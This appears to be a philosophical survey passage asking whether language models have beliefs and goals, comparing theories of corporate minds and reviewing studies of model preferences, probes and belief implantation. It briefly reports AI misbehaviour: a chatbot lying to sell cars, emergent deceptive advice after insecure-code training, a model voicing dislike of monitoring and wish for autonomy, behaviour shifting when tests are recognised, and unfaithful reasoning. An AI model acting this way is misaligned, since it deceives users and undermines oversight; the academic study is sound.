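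List also expects systems that we can interpret as agents to do well in Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. He treats successful interpretation as evidence of agency. This evidence is weaker than usual for a language model, because the model has learned from human-written text and may sound as if it has beliefs for that reason alone. One response is to examine the model's internal workings.

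### Inner states and dispositions to act

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", it might assign a high probability to "mat" and a low one to "aardvark". Developers first train the model to predict a vast amount of existing text. They usually then train it to give answers that people or other AI systems rate highly, which makes it behave like an assistant.

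In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They think nearly every theory of belief and desire requires some combination of the two.

They conclude that language models' internal states count as representations. They use five conditions from rival theories: the states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training. In one of their examples, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. A second, simpler program could then determine from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or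 blank, with an error rate of 1.7%.

Carrying information is not enough for belief. Ford would not believe an accurate sales forecast merely because it sat unread in a company filing cabinet. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also cite experiments in which a model's output depends on its internal states, as Ford's prices would depend on the forecast if the pricing team used it.

They reach no verdict on dispositions to act. They argue that being limited to producing text does not rule out having beliefs and desires, because a person who could act only by writing could still have them. Models can now also work as coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it.

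Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications. An agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it starts each session without memories, and its behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and prompts instead of one coherent set of desires. The point about instructions seems weak, since a builder whose only reason to finish a wall is a client's order can still want to finish it. The point about memory applies less widely now that some products keep notes between sessions. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because an agent like this resembles the company whose directors treat every vote as a separate contest.

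They worry most that a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it does not believe. The second reply is risky because if every inconsistency can count as a lie, no behaviour could show that the model lacks beliefs.

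Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier for people who define belief by inner states, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object that methods for matching inner states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should start from behaviour. This resembles the dispute over whether to study Ford's pricing team or its prices.

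### Names for new things

An argument from behaviour starts with the view that language models are like libraries, which pass on what people wrote without believing any of it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before, arguing that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text that used the same words.

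They think the view has more trouble when a model coins a name. Suppose a user describes several unnamed footpaths and asks a model to name them. The model calls the path beside the mill "Tarrow Lane", and later advises the user to avoid Tarrow Lane after heavy rain. The name seems to refer to that path, but it cannot have inherited this reference from earlier writers, because none of them called the path that.

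When a person coins a name, we can explain what it refers to by what the person intended to name. The same explanation would work for a language model that coins a name, if the model had intentions. Interpretivists can say that it does if ascribing intentions to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretivism is true, the problem of new names has a simple solution, and they stress that on this view even very simple creatures may have attitudes.

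A defender of the library view could reply that the *user* named the path by accepting the suggestion. If someone draws "Rex" out of a hat and gives that name to a dog, the hat has not named anything. This reply is weaker for a coding agent that names a file and uses the name to find it an hour later, before any person has seen it. But ordinary software has long created and retrieved temporary files this way, and few people would say that it intends their names to refer to them. The argument therefore depends on whether using a name to refer requires an intention. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some philosophers deny that it does, and hold that a model's words can have meaning because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whatever its psychology.

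### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to describe models without first settling what belief is. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that models are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The definition of a quasi-belief is as follows:

**A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of a system that believes it.**

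Quasi-desire is defined in the same way, and Chalmers calls the approach quasi-interpretivism. An interpretivist would use the same condition to define *belief* itself, which is a claim about belief that may be false. According to Chalmers, most philosophers think it is false. Quasi-interpretivism makes no such claim, because it only stipulates what a new word means.

The claim that language models have quasi-beliefs is still substantive, since a model would have none if its answers were so erratic that no interpretation helped us to predict them. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough for us to ascribe many quasi-beliefs to them, though not on every subject. Quasi-beliefs can also explain behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to give the most helpful answer and quasi-believes that a certain solution is the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution.

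Under this definition, a quasi-belief may or may not also be a real belief. People have quasi-beliefs too, because we can interpret them as believers, so we would need a further argument to say that models have *only* quasi-beliefs. In the announcement of a talk in May 2026, Chalmers called the models "at least quasi-agents". The definition also does not settle whether a model is conscious or which scheme of interpretation is appropriate.

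Quasi-interpretivism leaves open whether language models really believe anything. It is useful because it describes something the rival theories can agree on. An interpretivist will say that every quasi-belief is a belief, a functionalist will want to know which inner states produce it, and a fictionalist can say that quasi-beliefs are what make it apt to speak of a model's "beliefs". Quasi-interpretivism differs from interpretivism because it does not say that anything we can interpret as a believer really believes. It also differs from fictionalism, because "The model quasi-believes that the file is missing" can be literally true and involves no pretence. One could say in the same way that Ford quasi-believes that sales will fall, which would let people discuss Ford's plans without settling the dispute about group minds.

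Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the concept applies too widely to tell us much. By this standard even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to learn more about the person it was talking to. Congdon also notes that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, and thinks it may be clearer to say that models predict and steer.

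The objection that quasi-beliefs are too easy to ascribe seems to ask too much of a term that Chalmers introduced to set aside the question of real belief. The case of a model instructed to play a villain is a better objection. If the instruction reverses what the model says but not what it does when it edits a file, an interpreter can treat the villain's opinions as a performance. If it reverses all of the model's behavior, the interpreter has to ascribe the quasi-beliefs to something that lasts only as long as the instruction does.

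### Pretending and playing a part

Fictionalists about chatbots disagree about who is pretending. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) holds that the user is. On Mallory's view, a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which we treat the chatbot as a speaker.

The make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that the players are mainly interested in the real object they use in the game. If someone says that Lecce is in the heel of the Italian boot, the pretence that Italy is a boot helps the listener find a real town. Similarly, a user who pretends that a chatbot has told her the boiling point of ethanol may learn the real boiling point. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments, and we learn the temperature from a thermometer without supposing that it means to inform us. This view of chatbots is close to the make-believe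 account of companies.

In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed that a chatbot plays a character. In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger and Dung (2026) explain that many characters could fit the beginning of a conversation, and that each new word narrows the range, as when actors improvise a play. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, without ascribing the mistake to the actor. In the same way, we can ascribe beliefs to the character in a conversation without ascribing them to the model.

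Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth, although the model has information about their true value. If the chatbot tells a customer that a car is a bargain, the character is lying, but the model is not.

Mallory's account is about what a chatbot's words mean and how users can learn from them, while Shanahan's role-play account is about how to explain the behaviour that produces them. Someone could accept Shanahan's account and still think the words have their ordinary meaning, as an actor's lines do. On Mallory's account, the chatbot need not be playing a part, because the user does the pretending.

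An actor playing Hamlet has beliefs and desires of his own. Shanahan and colleagues deny that there is anything like this behind a chatbot's character, and say that it is "role play all the way down". The comparison with companies is weakest here, because in Hobbes's account the representative who speaks for a group is a person with a mind. Shanahan has since suggested a more modest reading, on which role play is mainly a helpful way of talking. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he notes that it lets us describe models in human terms "with a degree of impunity".

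In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users mostly interact. Berger and Dung note that Marks and colleagues leave open whether there is an agent with its own goals behind the character. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes simulating a character from generating a fictional one, and argues that the second description is better. Simulating a storm requires modelling how it develops, which a novelist doesn't have to do to write that it rained.

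Some philosophers accept that chatbots produce characters but deny that these are mere fictions. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which several players develop a character together. It argues on interpretivist grounds that such characters have minds. A fictionalist can answer that readers also interpret Sherlock Holmes successfully. But the character a coding agent plays can delete real files, so Pettit's reply about a company's constructed voice applies here too.

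### Arguments against belief in models

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words have no literal meaning. They reason that the words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, and that models cannot plausibly have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is almost the reverse of the argument from new names. Both link meaning to intention. Lederman and Mahowald start from the apparent fact that "Tarrow Lane" refers to a path, which would be easy to explain if the model had intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the claim that a model lacks the right intentions, and conclude that its words mean nothing. They consider and reject the reply that a model could rely on other speakers to fix what its words mean, as someone who cannot tell elms from beeches can still talk about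 elms. Relying on other speakers in this way may itself require an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also try to explain why a model's outputs seem meaningful anyway.

The premise that matters for the debate about belief is that models lack the right intentions. Interpretivists can reject it, and Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict leaves it open. Even if a model's sentences have no meaning, that does not settle whether the model has a mind. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who knows no French reading French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. The sentences may have no meaning when she speaks them, but she has plenty of beliefs. A company's press release raises no similar puzzle, because the people who wrote it meant something by it.

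DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems, which is the liberality objection again. Even if this objection defeats interpretivism, a model might still pass a test for mental states based on its inner states.

A more sweeping view is that models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns in their training text without understanding them. Berger and Dung read this view as denying models even quasi-beliefs, since it treats talk of a model's mind as misleading. That denial is hard to accept in the case of coding agents. If a test fails, someone who knows what the agent is trying to do can often predict that it will look for the error and run the test again.

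### Ordinary usage, and the gaps in the parallel

People already say that a chatbot knows the capital of Peru or thinks that a sentence is too long. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that this practice gives us some reason to ascribe knowledge, beliefs and desires to models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way. It recommends more caution about consciousness. In debates about AI, "deflationism" usually means denying that models have minds, so the paper is criticizing a different view from the one called deflationism in debates about companies. Its argument is more cautious than deflationism about companies, because it treats ordinary practice as a reason that other evidence could outweigh.

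Accounts of group belief that start from members have no real counterpart for language models, because a model has no members whose beliefs we could add up or who could make a joint commitment. The majority view in the training text is a poor substitute, since the people who wrote that text are not members of the model and later training can change the model's output. The library view comes closest to eliminative reductionism because it traces a model's output back to individual people, but it explains the model's words better than it explains a coding agent's choice of what to do next.

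| Position on companies | Counterpart for language models | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Realism based on functionalism | Models have beliefs if inner states represent the world and guide action in the right way | Close; Goldstein and Levinstein find representations but leave dispositions to act open |
| Interpretivism | Models have attitudes if ascribing them explains their behaviour well | Close; Lederman and Mahowald use this to explain new names, and DeVita objects that it ascribes too much |
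| Summative account | None | A model has no members |
| Joint commitment | None | A model has nobody in it to make the commitment |
| Eliminative reductionism | Models pass on meanings that people supplied, as libraries do | Partial; the people are authors, not members |
| Fictionalism | Users make believe that a chatbot is a speaker (Mallory), or the model plays a character (Shanahan) | Close for make-believe; looser for role play, which may have no actor behind it |
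| Deflationism | Ordinary usage gives some reason to ascribe beliefs (*Deflating Deflationism*) | Partial; other evidence can outweigh usage |
| Denial that a company is the right kind of thing to have attitudes | Models lack the intentions that meaning requires (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Partial; the argument is about language, and a company's staff can mean what they write |
| No established position | Quasi-interpretivism (Chalmers) | Chalmers's definition would also apply to companies |

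## Tests of whether language models have stable beliefs and goals

When an interpretivist says that a coding agent wants its program to pass a test, they are making a claim about how the agent would behave in many situations, and researchers can check that claim. A functionalist also needs to know what happens inside the model. Fictionalists can accept any result, but a fiction about what a model wants would be of little use if the model behaved erratically.

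Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating agents built on language models as normal agents, for four reasons. The underlying model has no memory between sessions, and small changes in wording can change its answers. Goldstein and Levinstein raise both of these points too. The model also picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently a second time. Finally, it receives everything as tokens, the pieces into which software breaks up text, so it may miss some of what is going on. An observer who gets two different answers may be unable to tell whether they came from one agent or two.

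Language models' lack of memory and reliance on tokens come from their design, and both still applied in late 2026. Researchers have to measure the effects of randomness and wording, and the newer results are more favourable to the models, with some large exceptions.

### The same question in different words

Beliefs are attitudes to propositions, not sentences, so someone who believes that the cup is to the right of the dog should also accept that the dog is to the left of the cup. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that language models fail this requirement because their degrees of confidence attach to phrasings. It adds that a model would refute this argument if its confidence stayed coherent when someone paraphrased or translated the question, and carried over to the claim's implications.

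Some early results supported the sceptics. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' answers to a survey about cultural values shifted when the researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the required reply format. These shifts were often larger than the differences between human cultures.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more consistency by asking for choices instead of ratings. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. To allow for some randomness, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

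P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also had cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, whereas choosing at random within each pair would produce them in 25%.

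The two results are compatible because pooled answers can be stable even when a single answer depends on the format. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent between the options, not inconsistent.

By October 2026 there was better evidence that wording matters less than Perrier and Bennett feared. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models repeatedly about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices settled quickly and stayed stable when the prompt, the order of the options or the amount of randomness changed. But the models disagreed with each other, even about the most probable choices. All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the result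 may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

### When the task changes

Rewording a question is a mild test of stability. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task during which the model made its choice. They told five models that they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave them no task. The models then compared countries, for example on which has better "vibes" or is more democratic.

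Changing the task made a statistically significant difference to Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the amount of randomness did so in 5%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive to the task, with 15 of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33. So more capable models may be more consistent across wordings but less consistent across tasks.

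Trhlik and colleagues also repeated part of the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three conditions.

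A human ghostwriter would also praise different countries in a newspaper and in a travel video, without changing her mind about any of them. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. An interpretivist can therefore still attribute one stable goal to the model, which is to write what suits the task. This explains the results well, but it makes it much harder to learn what the model values apart from any task. Asking the question without any context doesn't help, because the models treated it as a task of its own and answered in a formal, essay-like style.

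Trhlik and colleagues cite a similar result from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. A model might also answer differently when it recognises that a question is part of a test.

### A parliament inside one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model can be inconsistent for the same reason as a committee. If three voters rank three options as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each voter is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that switched between such rankings from one answer to the next would show similar cycles.

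Researchers tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. The models compared the populations of cities, the half-lives of isotopes and the funniness of jokes, and chose which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

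The main test is stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model has a single ranking plus random noise. If it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Nearly every combination of model and task broke this rule more often than noise could explain. A statistical model with several rankings usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as one with a single ranking. It needed the equivalent of almost five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, it needed only one for moral choices but about three for jokes.

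Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts", but a model can have several rankings without having several points of view. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 US cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like plain confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues also infer the rankings from the choices alone, and they acknowledge that some kinds of correlated error could look like several rankings.

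Even if the model is like a parliament, that does not make it a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The directors they describe notice when their votes conflict and respond. A model that used a different ranking for each answer would need some way to notice and respond to conflicts among its answers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found that GPT, Mistral and Llama models did not reliably stay consistent with their earlier answers to moral questions.

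### Responding to evidence

Beliefs should also change in the right way when new evidence arrives. Suppose a juror thinks a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. She then learns of a fingerprint that is nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and of independent testimony that is twice as likely if he is guilty. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of guilt become 9 × 2 = 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, whichever she hears first.

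*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes's theorem. But *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that the order of the evidence still mattered in a courtroom game. Models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, as though they were partly averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. Telling them to follow Bayes's theorem did not fix this.

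An interpretivist can live with a predictable bias like this one, since people are not perfect Bayesians either.

The lack of memory is a more serious problem. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions in which the model has to secretly choose something, such as an animal, and answer questions about it. If the model says that its animal can fly and later that it has no wings, it has contradicted itself. But a model that never chose an animal could also avoid contradicting itself, as long as all its answers together fit at least one animal.

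Researchers could detect this by returning to the same point in the game many times and asking the model to name the animal. If it said "elephant" half the time and "rhinoceros" the other half, it would be hard to argue that it had been thinking of an elephant all along. A functionalist would say that no inner state had fixed the answer, and an interpretivist can reach the same conclusion from the model's dispositions. A model that can write private notes could pass the test by writing down its choice at the start.

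### Acting on what it says

Offering people bets is a standard way to find out what they really believe. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubted that this would work for language models, which cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers have since given models decisions to make and checked whether the choices fit the models' stated probabilities. For example, if a model puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 70%, its treatment advice should reflect that number.

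Earlier studies had found mismatches between models' stated beliefs and their actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), which starts from an interpretivist definition of belief, found that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that whether stated probabilities measure belief is separate from whether they are coherent, since someone may sincerely act on incoherent probabilities.

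The evidence about goals is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues estimated models' utilities, then asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict many choices. The test also recorded only what the models said they would choose, so it doesn't show whether they would act that way.

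### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Functionalists need evidence about inner states. Researchers usually look for it with probes, small programs like the one that read the Othello board. A probe for belief tries to tell from the model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards that a state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as belief-like:

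- **Accuracy:** on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, the state mostly matches the truth.
- **Coherence:** the state respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model uses the state, in the way one uses a belief, to work out what to write.

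Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone to show that a probe has found a model's beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that had distinguished true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Its training sentences contained no negations, and when they tested it on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had been detecting something other than truth. Coherence is also insufficient, because a probe that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one that tracks "this is true".

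Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state by altering that state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If they pushed the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then advised someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that would be good evidence that the model had been relying on the belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a similar experiment on the Othello model. Researchers changed its internal activity from the pattern for a black piece on a square to the pattern for a white one, and the model then made moves that suited a white piece.

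### Teaching a model something false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested both behaviour and inner states. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In one condition, they stated the claim in the model's instructions as convincingly as they could. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

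Both methods affected more than direct answers. The model used the false temperature when it wrote software for an oven, and it took the extra heat into account when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. The methods differed when the researchers told the model to answer according to what it really believed, or had another model argue with it for four turns. The instructed model often gave up the claim, while the trained model usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model of it.

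Like the barrister with the doubtful client, the instructed model relied on the claim for its task and dropped it when the situation changed, so it seems better to say the model accepted the claim than believed it.

Training worked better for some claims than for others. A model trained to think that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But it could find the mistake in a text that stated this false law when the researchers asked it to. An interpreter would struggle to say what this model believes about gravity, and there may be no answer.

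Evidence from inside the model is harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the false claims as true whether the model had learned them from instructions or from training, so it missed the difference that appeared under pressure. Using the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues looked for any single pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They could detect most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible of those implanted by training, such as false reports of recent events. They warn that the model may believe even a falsehood they can detect, because the probe might be responding to some oddity of the invented documents.

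For an interpretivist, the trained model's behaviour is good evidence that it believes the oven should be hotter. A functionalist should be more cautious. The probes show that the model carries the relevant information, but Slocum and colleagues did not test whether altering the state the probes found would change the oven software.

### Beliefs and goals are different states

Most of this work on inner states concerns belief. Chalmers argues that researchers also need to know which attitude a model has to a proposition. A model that represents members of some group as often being refused loans may believe that this happens, or it may have it as a goal. Chalmers calls identifying these attitudes propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a coding agent, the record might include 80% confidence that a certain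 file contains the error and the goal of making a test pass.

No method that Chalmers examined could log what a model believes and wants. To train a probe for belief, researchers need sentences they already know to be true or false, and they have no comparable list of what a model wants. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained probes to predict utilities they had estimated from a model's choices, and the probes worked better on larger models. This shows that a model contains information about its choices, but not that it uses this information when it chooses. Many models also write out their reasoning, which would be an ideal log if it were reliable, but it often misstates why the model gave its answer and leaves things out.

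A working thought log would give functionalists most of what they require to attribute beliefs to a model, provided that changing an entry changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. It would not persuade someone who thinks that only conscious beings have beliefs. Chalmers therefore speaks of "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have. Like quasi-beliefs, they leave open whether belief requires consciousness.

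## Where companies and language models differ

Anyone recording what Ford believes and wants would have to distinguish Ford's beliefs and desires from those of its employees. This problem doesn't arise for a language model because, as far as anyone can tell, no part of the model has beliefs or desires of its own.

### Parts without minds

Because of this difference, the usual argument from parsimony does not apply to language models. Rupert says we should not attribute an intention to Microsoft to explain what its staff's intentions already explain. A model has no staff, so the alternative to ascribing beliefs to it is a description of numbers and calculations, much as the alternative for a person is a description of neurons. Moen's objection does not apply either, since a model has no members who could vote strategically. Parsimony still matters in general, because we would not need to ascribe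 beliefs to a model if a simple rule about which words tend to follow which predicted its behaviour just as well.

Realists also cannot apply the results about voting to a single model, because it has no members. The case for a model's beliefs therefore seems to depend almost entirely on whether the model meets the conditions for agency, though List does not put it this way.

The target challenge might apply to language models too, with users or developers in place of executives. Perhaps a user who tells a coding agent to repair a program is responsible for what it does, as a driver is responsible for where a car goes, and anyone who predicts the agent's behaviour is really interpreting the user. This is plausible if the user approves every step, but less so if she types one instruction and leaves. We can predict from her wishes that the agent will try to repair the program, but to predict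 which file it will change, we need to know what it has found out since she left.

Developers are less directly involved in what a model does than members are in what their company does. A company cannot act unless some of its members act, whereas List notes that an AI system, once running, may need little or no human input. Developers can also fail to foresee what a model will do. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found by chance that it now gave violent and deceptive advice on other subjects. Nobody could have predicted this from what the researchers wanted. Surprise alone proves little, since a car that skids also surprises its driver. But the model's answers on many subjects fitted a single malicious character, and someone who noticed this could predict more of them.

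### What a model's word is worth

On Pettit's account, a company's word binds it because its members go along with whoever speaks for it, and because outsiders can complain or sue if the members don't. Suppose a coding agent tells a user that it will ask before deleting any file. What, if anything, binds the agent to do so?

When a model says it will ask, that sentence may stay in the text from which the model works out its next words, which probably makes it more likely to ask. States inside a model can also guide what it does later. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Claude had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it steered the line towards that ending. This state is much like an intention, because it came before the action and guided it. But having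 a plan is different from having given one's word, since someone who planned to stay late but goes home owes an explanation only if they promised to stay.

Lasting memory does not obviously help. According to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), the memory systems of personal agents mainly store facts about the user, the user's preferences and past events. Tests of these systems also judge answers by what the user said or wants. An agent could therefore remember for months that a user dislikes early flights but keep no record of its own promise to check prices on Friday. Users can also often delete an exchange from the conversation, including any promise the agent made in it, whereas a company cannot erase a trade union's copy of an agreement.

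People or companies can make a language model's promise reliable. A developer can write software that blocks every deletion until the user agrees, but this would work just as well if the model had promised nothing. If an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will try to hold the airline to it.

This puts language models somewhere between the bond market, which makes no commitments, and a company, which can break its commitments and be held responsible for doing so. A model can contradict what it said an hour ago, but at present people can do little to hold the model itself to what it said. Pettit's reason for taking talk of a company's attitudes literally is therefore much weaker for a chatbot, although interpretivists and functionalists do not need that reason.

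Pettit calls an agent "conversable" if we can challenge its actions with reasons and get reasons back. One of List's referees suggested that a company may be conversable only because its members are, in which case a machine would have no members to get the ability from. List replied that a machine could have the ability through some other mechanism, though in 2021 he did not claim that any machine had it. Chatbots now answer objections fluently, but it is still unclear whether the reasons they accept in conversation go on to affect what they do.

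A model's talk of belief is also weaker evidence than a person's, because a model that has learned from human text would probably talk this way whether or not it had beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study in which researchers trained a model on just 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious. Afterwards, the model also said it disliked being monitored and wanted autonomy. If so little training can produce these statements, we can learn little from them about whether the model has a mind.

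A language model's words may still be good evidence of *which* belief to ascribe to it, if we have other grounds for ascribing any. If an agent writes that a file is missing and then creates a new one, its statement helped us predict what it would do. By contrast, the people who write a company's statements certainly have beliefs, but they may have been told to write something false.

### Which thing has the beliefs?

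Ford has a registered identity, and its minutes and contracts form a continuing record, so we usually know which company a belief is supposed to belong to. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Suppose two people ask the same chatbot whether a bridge is safe, and one of them has uploaded an engineer's report saying that it is not. The chatbot treats the bridge as unsafe in the conversation with the report and as safe in the other. The model contradicts itself if both beliefs belong to it, but there is no contradiction if each belongs to a separate conversation.

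Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent we talk to is tied to a conversation. In Beckmann and Butlin's summary, he rejects the idea that it is the model, meaning a design and a set of trained numbers (its weights), because a model is abstract, does not change as people talk to it, and behaves very differently in different conversations. He also rejects the idea that it is a particular machine, because one conversation may pass from a server in New York to others in Texas and California, while each server handles many conversations at once.

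A third candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines. Chalmers rejects this because a service can switch to a different model partway through the conversation without seeming to replace whoever the user was talking to. He prefers a thread, a series of running copies in which each one receives the conversation's history from the one before. In a passage Congdon quotes, Chalmers says passing on the history is roughly a "memory" relation.

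Beckmann and Butlin object that a switch of models destroys more than Chalmers allows. The new model cannot use the old one's internal states, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. If the switch came just after Claude had written "His hunger", the plan to end the line with "rabbit" would be lost, and the new model might end it with "habit". They conclude that the conversation would contain two minds, one after the other. If the same model moves to another server, it also rereads the transcript, but this recreates almost exactly the same states.

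Congdon considers a more extreme case, in which two models alternate after every word or piece of a word. He has not tried this but expects the result to be coherent, and he suggests that threads, if they exist at all, may last no longer than one such piece. An interpretivist could conclude instead that if we can interpret the whole conversation as one agent's, it does not matter how many models produced it.

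The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasts through the conversation, and that users have a "persisting interlocutor illusion". In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next, which is too little to make a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the internal states that later steps draw on. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it uses 64,000 separate streams of information from the previous 100. This answers the claim that there is too little connection, though someone could still doubt that it is the right kind.

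Simon Goldstein also ties agents to conversations, but for a different reason. He and Harvey Lederman hold that we should look for whatever we can predict well by ascribing a simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires. They propose that an agent in a conversation wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and has whatever goals the prompt gives it. In a comment on the pauldfr newsletter, Goldstein calls it misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model. He compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if the best theory of geology includes them. *Tools agents and sycophantic things* also treats each conversation as a separate subject, but only as a practical way to predict models, without any claim about their minds.

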